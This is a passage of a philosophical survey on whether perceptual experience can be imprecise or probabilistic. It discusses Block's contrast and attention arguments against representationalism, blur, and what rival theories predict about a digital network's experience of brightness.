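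### Confidence or precision in experience

Morrison thinks perception can involve confidence, as belief does. In one of his examples, someone looks at a tablecloth in a candlelit room. At first it looks red rather than brown, but no more likely to be crimson than scarlet. As more candles are lit, it looks increasingly likely to be crimson. Most philosophers would attribute the increasing confidence only to the person's beliefs. Morrison replies that the two kinds of confidence can differ. A figure in the distance can still look as though it is probably your friend Isaac even after you learn he is out of town.

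He supports his view by asking what people would believe if they trusted their experience completely. As a figure approached, their confidence that it was Isaac would rise gradually from none to certainty, and at some point it might be 55%. An experience that assigned 55% confidence would explain this easily, whereas one that simply represented the figure as Isaac should make them certain. An experience that represented the figure as "Isaac or Aaron" would give them no reason to favour Isaac slightly. For the same reason, an experience that represented a brightness as between 0.46 and 0.54 would not make someone more confident of 0.50 than of 0.54.

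The 55% might come from memory instead. The experience might represent only the figure's height, walk and hair colour, and the person might then judge how well these fit Isaac. They could trust the experience completely and still be unsure who it was. This reply is less convincing for the tablecloth, because people don't seem to work out its shade from other features.

Denison (2017), in *Precision, Not Confidence, Describes the Uncertainty of Perceptual Experience*, objects that people can't assign confidence until they have a set of possible answers. The person in the candlelit room may be sure that the cloth is red rather than blue but unsure whether it is scarlet or crimson, although the experience is the same. The state in the brightness example also has no single degree of confidence. If the distribution has a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the probability that the patch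 is brighter than 0.45 is about 99%, but the probability that it is brighter than 0.49 is about 69%.

Denison proposes that experiences vary in precision, meaning how finely they discriminate between values of a feature. She pictures a perceptual representation as a smooth curve over the possible values, broad when a person looks at an eye chart without glasses and narrow with them. A question such as "Is it an E or an F?" divides the curve into categories, and only then can the person work out how confident to be. Scientists can treat the curve as a probability distribution, but Denison doesn't think the experience has to feel probabilistic.

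Morrison (2017) replies in *Perceptual Confidence and Categorization* that this disagreement is mostly about words. He uses "confidence" for any assignment of subjective probability, including a smooth curve over infinitely many values, so Denison's curve would count as confidence if it is part of conscious experience. He also thinks perception categorizes some things automatically, as when people hear a speech sound as "ba" rather than "pa".

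But it is unclear whether experience depends on the curve's shape or only on its width. Suppose two distributions cover the same range of brightnesses, but one is flat and the other peaks at 0.50. If experience reflects only the width of the range, the two experiences could have the same character. Morrison is attracted to the view that experiences with the same character always distribute confidence in the same way, which implies that these two would differ in character. Introspection probably can't settle this for such a narrow range, because people can barely distinguish the brightnesses within it.

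### Why perception does not seem probabilistic

Block asks why, if the brain represents many possibilities with different probabilities, people don't experience the less probable ones. Neurons that respond most to a vertical grid also respond substantially to grids tilted by up to 30 degrees. Yet someone who looks straight at a vertical grid doesn't have even a faint or doubtful impression of a 30-degree tilt, and the grid doesn't look blurry. Block also rejects the idea that the experience presents only a determinable orientation, with no specific angle, because the experience would then leave out the most probable angle as well as the improbable ones.

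Part of this puzzle comes from looking at neurons one at a time. In the example with 25 spikes, a neuron responds at about 61% of its maximum when the brightness is 0.1 from its preferred value. But the distribution for the whole group has a standard deviation of only 0.02, so a brightness 0.1 from the mean has almost no probability. An experience that reflected the group's distribution would not include that brightness. Block anticipates this reply and objects that nobody has identified a mechanism by which the brain combines the neurons' responses this way. In an artificial network, researchers can look for such a mechanism in the next layer's weights.

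The puzzle is harder when two very different possibilities are both likely. The Necker cube is a line drawing that people can see as a cube viewed from either of two angles. They see one at a time, and don't experience each as having a 50% chance. Denison suggests that the underlying distribution has two narrow peaks and that the visual system selects one. Morrison agrees that one interpretation is selected, and says that the experience then assigns it full confidence.

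Block thinks that competition between neurons explains much of perception. In an experiment on monkeys, researchers stimulated neurons for two directions of motion. When the directions were more than 140 degrees apart, one suppressed the other. When they were closer together, the monkeys perceived an average. Block proposes that people are conscious only of the result of the competition. If so, the brain could process many possibilities while a person experiences just one.

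A study of epilepsy patients suggests how the losing possibilities could still affect behaviour. Block reports that the patients decided whether noisy images showed faces or houses while electrodes recorded their brain activity. Their decisions depended on how strongly the brain responded for both faces and houses, but their confidence depended only on the response that matched their decision. This is a difficulty for Morrison's later argument from brain science, which places experience somewhere in the middle of a stream of activity from the senses to behaviour. If there is confidence early in the stream and behaviour depends on it, Morrison takes this as a reason to think that experience includes it too. But information could affect behaviour without passing through experience, much as the losing response affected the patients' decisions without affecting their confidence.

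Even if competition leaves only one possibility, that possibility need not be exact. Nave (2021), in *Visual experience in the predictive brain is univocal, but indeterminate*, distinguishes experience that presents a single interpretation of the world from experience that presents the world in full detail. Nave expects a single interpretation in any system that models its world in order to act, but argues that human experience lacks full detail. A person could therefore see a patch only as grey, without the experience specifying its exact shade.

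### Seeing blurrily and seeing something fuzzy

Imprecise content might not appear in experience as blur. Smith (2007), in *Translucent experiences*, distinguishes blurred vision from seeing something fuzzy. Someone with good eyesight can see clearly that a cloud has no sharp edge, whereas a short-sighted person without glasses sees the sharp edges of a printed letter blurrily. If that person's sight improved, they would think they could see the letter better, not that it had changed.

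Smith uses blur to argue against transparency, the claim that when people introspect they find only the things they perceive and the properties these seem to have. Smith thinks people are also aware of blur, which doesn't seem to be a property of the things they see and so must be a feature of the experience. Many representationalists defend their view by appealing to transparency.

Dretske answers that a blurred experience represents its object as having fuzzy edges. The experience itself need not be fuzzy, because even sharply printed words can represent something as fuzzy. Smith objects that blurred vision would then be the accurate way to see a cloud, and that it would lead people to believe something fuzzy was in front of them, when in fact it makes them unsure what is there.

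According to Smith, the philosopher Michael Tye has a better answer. When people see a sharp edge clearly, their experience represents where the edge is. When they see a fuzzy edge clearly, it represents that there is no sharp boundary there. When they see blurrily, it doesn't specify exactly where the boundary is. A blurred experience therefore represents less than a clear one, without misrepresenting the edge.

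Smith replies that experiences can leave things open without being blurred. A distant object's outline can look sharp even when its surface details are missing, and fog hides detail without blurring vision. He also thinks that objects at the edge of the visual field don't look blurred, although vision there doesn't specify their boundaries precisely. If he is right about this, even imprecision about edges isn't enough to make an experience blurred.

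His more general objection is that blur adds no condition that the world could meet or fail to meet, so it can't be part of how an experience represents the world. This seems too strong for moderate blur. A person without glasses may be unable to tell an E from an F, but their experience still rules out a letter twice the size. It is accurate only if the letter's edges are within certain bands, which get wider as the blur increases. Smith could accept this and still say that people notice the width of the bands as a feature of their experience. His argument would then count against transparency but not against representationalism, which he allows could survive without it. Michael Pace reached a similar conclusion in 2007.

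Morrison offers another way to distinguish looking at a sharp black dot without glasses from looking at a smudge with them. He thinks the blurred experience divides its confidence among sharp-edged dots of different sizes, while the clear one assigns confidence to a smudge. Denison, by contrast, claims that the two experiences can be exactly alike. The visual system can usually distinguish the two cases using other cues, such as whether anything else in the scene is in focus.

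Uncertainty about the position of a sharp edge is easy to confuse with a fuzzy edge because both can give the same average brightness at every point. Suppose a dark area with a brightness of 0.2 meets a light area with a brightness of 0.8 at a sharp edge, which is equally likely to be anywhere in a band 1 millimetre wide. Averaged over these possible positions, the brightness rises steadily from 0.2 to 0.8 across the band, as it would across a fuzzy edge. But the actual brightness at the middle of the band is either 0.2 or 0.8 if the edge is sharp, and 0.5 if it is fuzzy. A network that stored only the average for each point couldn't represent this difference, but one that represented whole arrangements of light and dark, as in Peacocke's sets of scenes, could.

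These arrangements are alternatives, so an experience can leave all of them open without contradiction. In 2013 Keith Allen proposed instead that a blurred experience represents an edge as being in several places at once, and so provides too much information rather than too little. This would explain why blurred edges seem spread out, but it would make every blurred experience inaccurate.

### A coarse shade with sharp edges

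Suppose a person or a network looks at a uniform grey patch on a white background. The experience represents the patch's brightness only as between 0.46 and 0.54, but represents the position of its edges to within a tenth of a millimetre. The patch is slightly darker or lighter in different scenes that fit this content, but its edges are in almost exactly the same place. Those edges are sharp in every scene, with no gradual fade from grey to white.

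The content also has to represent the patch as uniform. If it gave a separate range for each point, it would leave open whether the patch was mottled, with a brightness of 0.47 at one point and 0.53 at the next, though it wouldn't represent any mottling. If the background were a similar grey, with a brightness of 0.52, the range alone wouldn't guarantee a visible edge. A separate process that compared neighbouring regions, like Papineau's difference detector, could still represent a sharp edge.

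Nothing in this content counts as blur on any of the accounts above. It doesn't represent a fuzzy edge, as Dretske's account requires, leave the edge's position open, as Tye's requires, or place the edge in several positions. Smith's example of a distant object with a sharp outline suggests that people have similar experiences, in which the outline is clear but the surface is indeterminate. Lee likewise allows that an experience could be precise about one property and imprecise about another.

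Imprecise content therefore doesn't have to look blurred, because blur involves the positions of edges and details, and the imprecision here involves only the shade. This also weakens the intuition that experiences of colour must be exact because they look clear. A painted wall with crisp corners would look clear even if the experience didn't specify its exact shade.

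## Block's argument that precision in experience and in content come apart

If content grounds phenomenal character, an experience can become sharper only if its content becomes sharper by a matching amount. Block argues that this isn't true of human vision. His main examples concern contrast, which vision scientists calculate by dividing the difference in luminance (reflected light) between the lightest and darkest parts of a pattern by the sum of their luminances. Stripes with luminances of 65 and 35 have a contrast of 30%, and stripes with luminances of 55 and 45 have a contrast of 10%.

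### Four patches around a cross

In the first example, four small striped patches surround a cross at equal distances. The patch above the cross has a contrast of 30%, the one below it 15%, and the ones to the left and right 10%. When a person keeps their eyes on the cross, all four patches look roughly equal in contrast, although people vary. If the person looks directly at the upper patch and the right-hand patch in turn, the upper one clearly looks higher in contrast.

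The patches look equal because vision is more sensitive to contrast in some parts of the visual field than in others. Along the vertical line through the cross, it is about 65% more sensitive below the cross than above it. It is also more sensitive along the horizontal line than along the vertical one. Researchers think the causes are anatomical. Similar differences appear when people compare a patch on the screen with one they saw up to three seconds earlier, so the differences don't depend on a process that compares neighbouring regions, such as Papineau's difference detector.

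Block builds his argument on the 30% patch above the cross and the 10% patch to its right:

1. In peripheral vision, the two patches look the same in contrast. If content grounds character, the two percepts attribute the same contrast to them.
2. Both percepts are accurate.
3. The content they share must therefore cover at least 10% to 30%.
4. When a person looks straight at each patch in turn, the patches look "determinately different", which means that the characters of the two experiences do not almost completely overlap.
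5. If two things look the same in peripheral vision and determinately different in central vision, experience is more precise in central vision. Block calls this the phenomenal precision principle.
6. Experience of contrast is therefore more precise in central vision.
7. Representationalism requires the content to be more precise there too, by a matching amount.
8. Experiments suggest that it isn't.

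Step 1 depends on character being grounded in content. If character only supervened on content, the patches could look the same while their contents were quite different. Block allows that experience may be coarser than content, so that some small differences in content don't affect how things look. But a representationalist who used this to reject step 1 would have to claim that a difference of 20 percentage points goes unnoticed, and Block puts the just noticeable difference at these contrasts at about 2 points.

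Block defends step 2 by arguing that each percept can be accurate by itself, even though seeing the patches as equal is an illusion. Random noise in the visual system makes the same patch look slightly different from one moment to the next. If differences between places in the visual field produced illusions, differences between moments would too, and most perception would be inaccurate. Block rejects that conclusion because he thinks percepts have content only through a history of accuracy.

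He applies this reasoning only to properties that come in degrees. A face midway between male and female tends to look male in some parts of the visual field and female in others. Both percepts are inaccurate, because an accurate one would represent the face as androgynous.

### Sensitivity and precision

Block's evidence for step 8 comes from an experiment that Robert Hess and David Field published in 1993. Participants saw a striped patch between two others, and judged whether it differed from them in position and whether it differed in contrast. Block reports that position error increased by a factor of 14 from the centre of vision to the periphery, while contrast error did not increase significantly. For the coarsest stripes, the measurements extended to 30 degrees from the line of sight. Fine stripes look like uniform grey that far out, so Hess and Field used only stripes that people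 could see there. Critics disputed the study's explanation of these results but not the results themselves.

The uneven perception of the four patches seems to conflict with this finding. Block answers that the patches show differences in sensitivity, while Hess and Field measured precision. To see how one can vary without the other, suppose the visual system's response to a patch is its contrast multiplied by 1 above the cross and by 3 to the right of it. A 30% patch above and a 10% patch to the right then both produce a response of 30, so they look the same.

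Suppose also that the noise is always a tenth of the response. A patch with 20% contrast then produces a response of 20 with noise of 2 above the cross, and a response of 60 with noise of 6 to the right of it. In both places, a difference of 2 percentage points in contrast changes the response by as much as the noise. People would therefore discriminate contrasts equally well in the two places, although one is three times as sensitive as the other. If the noise were instead the same size everywhere, people would discriminate better in the more sensitive place.

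But equal discrimination doesn't show that the contents are equally wide. Block himself points out that people could tell two contrasts apart even if their contents were very wide and almost identical. A visual system with little noise could have contents 20 points wide in the periphery and 5 points wide at the centre, and still discriminate equally well in both places, as long as the ranges shifted smoothly with contrast. Hess and Field's result is direct evidence about noise, and it supports a conclusion about content only if width varies with noise.

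A representationalist can also ask why the result tells us about content but not about experience. The participants presumably saw the patches consciously, so if their equal errors are evidence that the contents were equally precise, they also seem to be evidence that the experiences were equally precise. In that case there is no mismatch. Block replies that the anatomical differences across the visual field must affect unconscious perception in the same way as conscious perception. That is a reason to think the result holds for perception in general, but not that it excludes conscious experience.

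### Attention changes apparent contrast

Block's second example is about attention. Watzl's *Can Representationism Explain How Attention Affects Appearances?* describes an old disagreement. Gustav Fechner, who founded the measurement of sensation, thought that a clock's beat sounds no louder however hard people attend to it, while William James thought that a note in a chord probably sounds a little louder when people listen for it.

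In 2004, Marisa Carrasco, Sam Ling and Sarah Read tested this with contrast. Participants looked at a central point while a dot appeared briefly at the centre, on the left or on the right. A dot on one side drew their attention there without an eye movement. Two tilted, striped patches then appeared, one on each side, and participants reported the tilt of the patch with the higher contrast. This gave the researchers a comparison of contrast, although the answer itself was about tilt. One patch always had a contrast of 22%, and the other, the test patch, varied. Two patches matched when participants chose each equally often. Fink gives these results:

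| Position of the dot | Contrast of the test patch that matched the 22% patch |
|---|---|
| Centre | 22% |
| Side of the 22% patch | 28% |
| Side of the test patch | 16% |

An attended 22% patch therefore matched an unattended 28% patch. If both percepts are accurate and the patches look the same, their shared content covers at least 22% to 28%. The range can be wider when the patches are at different distances from the centre: in Block's example, an attended 16% patch looks like an unattended 28% patch, so the content has to cover 12 percentage points. Yet the 22% and 28% patches look different when a person looks straight at each in turn. Block concludes that experience is more precise with direct, attentive vision, and asks whether content is also more precise.

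### Whether participants just preferred the attended patch

The psychologist Keith Schneider objects that the dot may affect people's choices rather than how the patches look. When two patches look equal, participants might choose the one that caught their attention. Carrasco's group tested this by asking participants to report the patch with the lower contrast. A bias toward the attended patch would have led them to choose it more often, but they chose it less often, as if its contrast were higher. The effect was sometimes slightly smaller with this question, which suggests a small bias in addition to a real change in appearance.

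The effect also depends on which property people judge. Attention makes colours look more saturated, but it doesn't make a colour between blue and purple look bluer. If people simply tended to favour the attended patch, both judgements should have been affected.

Further evidence comes from an aftereffect. People who stare at stripes tilted to the left then see vertical stripes as tilted to the right. Ling and Carrasco found that attending to the first stripes strengthened this aftereffect as much as raising their contrast by about 11% to 14% would have. Block argues that such aftereffects arise in perception, not in decision-making.

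Massimo Turatto and colleagues suggested instead that attention changes perception without changing conscious experience. In their study, participants judged an unattended moving patch to be as fast as an attended one that was about 10% slower. But when two unattended patches differed in speed by 10%, participants said they saw no difference. Block replies that answers of "same" or "different" also depend on how large a difference has to seem before people report it. Researchers who corrected for this in another experiment still found an effect of attention, though a slightly smaller one. Together, these results make it likely that attention changes how contrast looks, and Watzl also accepts that it does.

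### Whether attention narrows content

Block also needs evidence that attention to a place does not make contents more precise. In one experiment he cites, Christopher Asplund and colleagues used the attentional blink, a lapse in which people often miss a second target that appears 200 to 400 milliseconds after the first. They showed participants a rapid series of coloured disks that included two squares. Participants reported the colour of the second square on a wheel of 180 colours.

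Answers were more scattered when the second square appeared during the blink. The researchers modelled this as a mixture of trials on which participants missed the square and guessed at random, and trials on which their answers clustered around the correct colour as tightly as when there was no blink. Withdrawing attention therefore made people miss more squares without making the colours they did see less precise.

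Ling and colleagues ran another experiment, using moving dots. If attention works by strengthening all responses equally, it should help when most of the noise is inside the visual system, but not when the display itself is very noisy, because it would strengthen the display's noise too. If attention works by suppressing responses to irrelevant directions, it should help most with noisy displays. They found that attention to a place helped only with low-noise displays, while attention to a direction of motion helped with both low-noise and noisy displays. Recordings from single neurons in monkeys also suggest that attention to a place doesn't narrow the range of orientations a neuron responds to.

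These experiments are a weak basis for a claim about contrast. Attention does not change apparent hue, so the problem of mismatched appearances never arose in the colour experiment. Directions of motion, unlike contrasts, have no zero point and no natural order from less to more. Block has a general reason to expect the same result for contrast. To make a content more precise, the visual system would have to suppress responses to some contrasts, and attending to a place provides no basis for suppressing one contrast rather than another. He also cites some evidence from contrast detection, but acknowledges that studies of such magnitudes are harder to interpret.

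### Whether attention distorts

A representationalist could avoid wide contents by saying that attention makes some percepts inaccurate. Watzl defends this reply by first showing that Block's 2010 argument has the same structure as a familiar argument about colour. Suppose tomatoes look red to one person, Vert, and green to another, Invert, because their visual systems are wired differently. It seems that their experiences can't both be accurate, because no surface is both red and green all over. They can't both be inaccurate either, or colour experience would be wrong almost everywhere. But calling only one of them accurate would be arbitrary.

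The problem for representationalism is that an experience's content is supposed to determine whether the experience is accurate. Watzl shows that the argument needs several assumptions besides representationalism, including that every experience is definitely accurate or inaccurate, and that an experience can't be accurate if calling it accurate would be arbitrary. In the version about attention, the two experiences are of the same patch, one with attention and one without. One solution is to say that the experiences represent ranges, which allows both to be accurate. Block's 2015 objection to this solution is that the ranges may be too wide to match the precision of experience.

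Watzl prefers to reject the assumption that attention leaves perception accurate. On this view, attention can exaggerate contrast because an exaggerated percept is more useful, though less accurate. A percept could then represent a fairly exact contrast that is slightly wrong. According to Block, Watzl holds that perception would be most accurate in an ideal case with no attention or with equal attention to everything.

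Block objects that people are never in this ideal case, so almost every percept of contrast would be inaccurate, which conflicts with the requirement of a history of accuracy. He also doubts that perception is accurate only at a particular level of attention. Attention varies in complicated ways from place to place and moment to moment, and a phone conversation reduces attention to everything in view. If accuracy required a certain amount of attention, everything a person saw during the call might be an illusion.

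As with point contents, this objection is much weaker if a history of small, useful errors is enough to give a percept its content. Watzl's reply also fits attention better than it fits the four patches. Exaggerating whatever a person attends to could help them act, but it is less obvious how seeing contrast more weakly above the line of sight would help. A representationalist could still regard the weaker percepts as errors without claiming that they are useful.

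Jung proposes that content also depends on attention's role in guiding action, which would mean that neither percept is an illusion. This could explain why the same patch looks different with and without attention, but it does less to explain why an attended 22% patch looks the same as an unattended 28% patch. Those two percepts have different roles in action, so on Jung's account they should differ in content. The dot in Carrasco's experiments also attracts attention automatically, whatever the participant is trying to do. And if content is more than a condition of accuracy, the range of cases that would make it accurate is no longer enough to measure its precision. Jung would need another measure of precision to answer Block's later argument.

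### Ranges that move without narrowing

A more direct objection to the phenomenal precision principle in step 5 is that two contents can become easier to distinguish because they move apart, even if neither gets narrower. Block himself says that if contents were 20 points wide in central vision too, the content for the 10% patch could be 0% to 20%, and the content for the 30% patch would be 20% to 40%. These ranges share only the value 20%. The patches would therefore look determinately different in central vision, even though their contents were as wide as the 10% to 30% range they share in the periphery.

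We would expect the 30% patch to have a lower range in peripheral vision, because that part of the visual field is less sensitive. The range for the 10% patch doesn't have to shift, since ranges of 10% to 30% and 30% to 50% also share only one value. The same reply applies to attention. A range shared by the attended 22% patch and the unattended 28% patch has to be only 6 points wide. In central vision, ranges of that width centred on the true values would run from 19% to 25% and from 25% to 31%.

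A representationalist can therefore accept steps 1 to 4 and reject the principle. A shorter version of Block's argument leaves out the principle and rests on the question of how content could explain the change in appearance without a change in precision. The contents can explain it because they have changed position.

Block could strengthen his case with patches that are closer together. If central contents are 20 points wide, the ranges for patches of 22% and 28% run from 12% to 32% and from 18% to 38%. They share 14 of their 20 points, an overlap of 0.7 on Lee's measure. For patches 2 points apart, the overlap is 0.9. Block's example of almost complete overlap, between the ranges 10% to 30% and 10.5% to 30.5%, is 0.975 on the same measure.

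The argument would therefore be much more convincing if patches about 2 points apart looked determinately different when people saw them one at a time. But a 2-point difference is close to the smallest people can notice, and someone who detects it may know that the patches differ without having very different experiences of them. Block acknowledges that the claim of determinate difference needs more justification than any other premise.

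### Fink's doubts about phenomenal precision

Fink questions whether an experience has a single degree of precision. A person who sees a specific dark red, which he calls cayenne66, seems to experience it as cayenne66, as red, and perhaps as a colour. If each of these has its own precision, one experience has several degrees of precision. If only the most specific one counts, and every colour experience includes some exact shade, all colour experiences are equally precise. The same follows if only the most general one counts. Fink concludes that precision can vary only if people can experience something as red without experiencing any specific shade.

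Block accepts that such experiences are possible, but he doesn't think his argument depends on them. In his view, precision belongs to the representation of a particular property. One experience could represent both cayenne66 and red, the first more precisely than the second. But we would need evidence that vision represents each property. A person can recognise a 1961 Jaguar by looking, but their vision may represent only its shape and colours. The argument about contrast avoids this complication because it compares how precisely people experience the same property in different conditions.

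Fink points out that accepting experiences of red without a specific shade may cause trouble for Block's interpretation of a well-known experiment by George Sperling. People who briefly saw a grid of letters could name only three or four of them, but they could name the letters in any single row if a tone picked out that row after the grid had disappeared. Block takes this as evidence that they experienced the specific shapes of all the letters but could report only some. His opponents reply that people experienced most of them only as letters of some kind. Block does not think the mere possibility of such experiences undermines his interpretation.

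Fink's reconstruction of the argument also differs from Block's version in whether experience or content becomes less precise in the periphery. Fink assumes that any way for contrast to look can occur anywhere in the visual field, with or without attention, which would make experience equally precise everywhere. He estimates that the just noticeable difference for contrast increases from about 1 point in central vision to about 3 in the periphery, and treats content as less precise there. Block thinks that experience becomes less precise in the periphery while content stays the same. Both versions conflict with grounding, but they can't both be right about contrast, and Hess and Field's results count against Fink's estimate, at least for coarse stripes.

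Block's own example, from touch, resembles Fink's. Touch on the fingertip is about 5 times as acute as on the palm and about 20 times as acute as on the forearm. But when Block touches each place with a single pencil point, its location feels almost equally precise. If he is right, precision varies much more in content here than in experience. Worth Boone, another philosopher, thinks the precision of the two matches. Block answers that Boone relied on judgements of whether one point or two were touching the skin, which may reflect how sure people are about the number of points. Block's own judgement is no easier to check, and he admits that people's theories can influence such reports.

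### Testing whether contrast looks sharper at the centre

The argument depends most on step 6, the claim that people experience contrast more precisely in central vision. If experiences were equally precise in central and peripheral vision, representationalism would predict equally precise contents. The phenomenal precision principle doesn't establish step 6, because contents can move farther apart without becoming narrower. Block also appeals to introspection. When people look straight at lined paper, the contrast between the lines and the spaces seems crisp, and when they move the paper about 30 degrees to the side, the contrast seems less precise.

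But people also perceive the position of the lines much less precisely in the periphery. They may mistake uncertainty about where the lines are for uncertainty about contrast. An experimenter could test this by randomly shifting the lines of a patch at the centre of vision until people's position errors were as large as they are in the periphery. Participants would then compare this patch with an ordinary one in the periphery and say which had the more definite contrast. The experimenter would have to check that contrast errors were still equal in the two places. Some trials should include patches whose contrast fluctuated, to make sure that participants' answers depended on contrast and not just on the position of the lines.

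If the central patch no longer seemed to have a more definite contrast, the crispness of central vision would probably come from position, which content also represents more precisely at the centre. Representationalism could then easily explain the difference. If the contrast still seemed more definite at the centre, Block would have evidence for step 6 that did not depend on the phenomenal precision principle, but he would still need to show that equal contrast errors mean equally wide contents.

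## What each theory predicts for an artificial network

If Block is right, an experience can become more precise without its content becoming more precise. Representationalists who think that content grounds phenomenal character deny this, and other philosophers think that content doesn't determine what experiences are like at all. These views lead to different predictions about a network. Suppose a network experiences brightness when it receives an image of a grey patch. As in the earlier example, brightness runs from 0 to 1, and one activation equals the brightness plus bell-shaped noise with a standard deviation of 0.02.

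Engineers could change this network in four ways. They could round the activation from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, double the noise to 0.04, or average 100 units with independent noise, which would reduce the noise to 0.002. They could also make the later layers use the activation only to classify the patch as dark (below 0.4), medium, or bright (above 0.6). The predictions below are derived from the theories and this example, not taken from what the theories' defenders have said about networks.

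### If content determines the experience

If content grounds character, an experience is exactly as precise as its content. Every experience is then exact if its content is a point, whatever the engineers do to the network. With 4 bits, the network can experience only 16 exact brightnesses, and it will usually experience a patch with a brightness of 0.52 as exactly 0.531. Doubling the noise makes the experience vary more from one look to the next, and averaging makes it vary less, but neither changes how precise the experience is on a single look.

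If the content is a range, its width depends on the noise and the rounding. A range that is right 95% of the time is about 0.08 wide with 16 or 8 bits and 0.10 wide with 4. It is 0.16 wide if the noise doubles, and 0.008 wide if the network averages 100 units and stores the result precisely enough. The 95% is arbitrary, but the widths would be in the same order at other percentages.

These widths assume that content reflects the network's current noise. If content depends instead on a history of success in training, then rounding the network after training, as engineers often do, or doubling its noise wouldn't immediately change the ranges. Each activation would still represent a range 0.08 wide, so the network would experience brightness as sharply as before. But that range would be right about 86% of the time with 4 bits, or 68% with doubled noise, instead of 95%.

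A similar issue arises if experiences have probabilistic content. A network may have a second output that estimates the variance of its error. If this estimate rises when the noise doubles, the distribution widens and the experience presumably becomes more blurred. If the estimate stays the same, so does the experience, and the network is overconfident.

The effect of coarse later layers depends on what determines content. If content depends only on what causes the activation, coarse later layers don't change it. If content depends on how later layers use the activation, every activation between 0.4 and 0.6 has the same content, and the network experiences the patch only as medium. If content is probabilistic, the later layers might use a probability for each category. For a distribution with a mean of 0.59 and a standard deviation of 0.02, the probabilities would be 69% for medium and 31%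 for bright.

### If the experience belongs to the vehicle

Papineau (2023), in *Précis of The Metaphysics of Sensory Experience*, argues that experiences are intrinsic states of people, with no essential connection to anything outside them. He borrows Block's phrase "mental paint" for the qualities of experience that don't consist in representing anything, and says that experience is "all paint". He accepts that experiences represent the world, but only in the way that the sentence "Elvis once visited Paris" does, since the same marks could have meant something else or nothing.

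Papineau argues that an experience is a concrete event with causes and effects, whereas having a condition of accuracy is an abstract relation to a possible state of affairs, so the two can't be the same thing. The philosopher Adam Pautz objects that a representational property can have effects if it depends on physical facts in the right way. In *Responses to Mendelovici, Pautz, and Byrne* (2023), Papineau replies that science has found no other causes that consist in relations to abstract things.

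Rounding shows how this view differs from representationalism. Suppose a 16-bit activation is 0.5127, and rounding to 8 bits changes it to 0.5137. If the content is a 95% range, it shifts only from 0.473–0.553 to 0.474–0.554. If content depends on use and no later layer responds to a difference of 0.001, the content doesn't change at all. For a representationalist, the experience therefore stays the same or almost the same. Papineau points out that if representationalism explains content by correlations with the environment, a different internal state would feel the same if it were correlated with the same external condition, which he finds counterintuitive. If character belongs to the vehicle, 0.5127 and 0.5137 are different states and could feel different even though they stand for the same brightness.

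But they wouldn't have to feel different. In his paper on colour, Papineau identifies an experience's character with "syntactic" features of the vehicle. A sentence has the same syntax in any typeface, and the last digits of an activation might matter as little as the typeface. If the relevant feature is which of a hundred outputs is active, as in his model of colour classification, rounding affects the experience only when it changes which output is active. A vehicle theory therefore makes no definite prediction about rounding until someone specifies which features of the vehicle matter.

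The exactness of a number in the network doesn't settle whether the experience would be exact or blurred either. Papineau denies that parts of an experience have the properties they represent. For example, the brain activity involved in seeing a round orange isn't round. In the same way, an exact activation need not have an exact brightness quality, and a coarse 4-bit activation could have a sharp quality for each of its 16 values.

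Averaging 100 units produces a new state, the average, without changing the units themselves, so it affects how exact an experience is only if the experience is based on the average. Similarly, later layers that sort activations into coarse categories don't change those activations, so they matter only if the experience is based on the categories.

### If discrimination fixes the qualities

According to Rosenthal, an observer's mental qualities correspond to the differences between stimuli that the observer can detect. With a criterion of 75% correct, the original network's brightness scale contains about 52 just noticeable differences. This number stays the same with 8 bits. With 4 bits it falls to about 30, because the network often stores the same value for both patches and has to guess. It is 26 when the noise is doubled and about 520 when 100 units are averaged.

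Coarse later layers would leave only a few qualities, and the map would be very uneven. The network would distinguish brightnesses of 0.385 and 0.415 about 77% of the time, because they lie on either side of the boundary between dark and medium. It would do no better than chance with 0.45 and 0.55, although these are more than three times as far apart. An experimenter would have to check every way the network might respond to a difference, because Rosenthal counts any sign of discrimination, even if it is unconscious.

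Rosenthal expects qualities to differ slightly between individuals, and within one individual over time, as the ability to discriminate varies. A network's qualities would therefore change as soon as its ability to discriminate did, even without further training.

| View | 16, 8 and 4 bits | Noise doubled | 100 units averaged | Only a coarse category used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point content | Always exact, with fewer possible values | Exact but more variable | Exact and steadier | Exact, perhaps with only three values |
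| Range content | Width 0.08, 0.08 and 0.10 | Width 0.16 | Width 0.008 | No change, or 0.2 for "medium" if use fixes content |
| Probabilistic content | Standard deviation 0.020, 0.020 and 0.027 | 0.040, if the network represents the extra noise | 0.002 | No change, or probabilities for three categories |
| Character belongs to the vehicle | May change at either step, with no set effect on sharpness | More variable | Depends on whether the vehicle is the units or the average | No change, if the activation is the vehicle |
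| Discrimination fixes qualities | About 52, 52 and 30 just noticeable differences | 26 | About 520 | Very few |

The vehicle view differs most clearly from the others on the change from 16 to 8 bits. This change barely affects the content or the discrimination, just as it barely affects language models' test scores, but the vehicle view allows it to change the experience. Nobody could detect such a change in experience from the network's answers, because they would stay the same.

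### Whether experience needs analogue magnitudes

All these predictions assume that a digital network can experience brightness. Some people object that digital machines jump between separate values, whereas experience needs magnitudes that vary smoothly. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence?* (2025), which classifies objections to the idea of conscious AI, points out that people can raise this objection even if they believe the right computation is enough for consciousness, because they may think that the computation has to be analogue, or partly analogue.

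*Panpsychism and AI Consciousness* (Arvan and Maley, 2022) develops an objection of this kind that doesn't depend on smoothness. It defines an analogue representation as one in which a physical magnitude increases or decreases with the magnitude it represents. The liquid in a thermometer gets taller as the temperature rises. A car's fuel gauge can be analogue even if it displays a segmented bar, because the number of segments falls with the amount of fuel. A digital thermometer isn't analogue in this sense, because its display doesn't get bigger when it changes from 72 to 73. Rounding an activation to one of 16 values therefore wouldn't by itself make it less analogue.

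Arvan and Maley argue that brains are at least partly analogue. As a sound gets louder, neurons in the inner ear fire faster and the sound seems louder to the listener, so magnitudes in the world, the nervous system and experience rise together. An ordinary digital computer has no physical magnitude that rises with the quantity it represents, as the firing rate does. Suppose an 8-bit network stores a brightness as 127, which is 01111111 in binary, and the next brightness up as 128, which is 10000000. If five volts stands for 1 and zero volts for 0, the number of circuit elements at five volts falls from seven to one as the brightness increases.

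This is a problem for experience only on certain theories. Arvan and Maley's argument assumes micropsychism, the view that consciousness, or something it is made from, exists in the smallest parts of the physical world and combines to form experiences like ours. Suppose five volts comes with a tiny experience of red and zero volts with a tiny experience of green. A row of bits would then produce a jumble of red and green, whatever the bits represented. Arvan and Maley compare the result to static on an old television. More voltage levels wouldn't help, because a machine with ten levels would store 828 as eight, two and eight volts, and eight volts would stand for 800 in the first position and 8 in the last.

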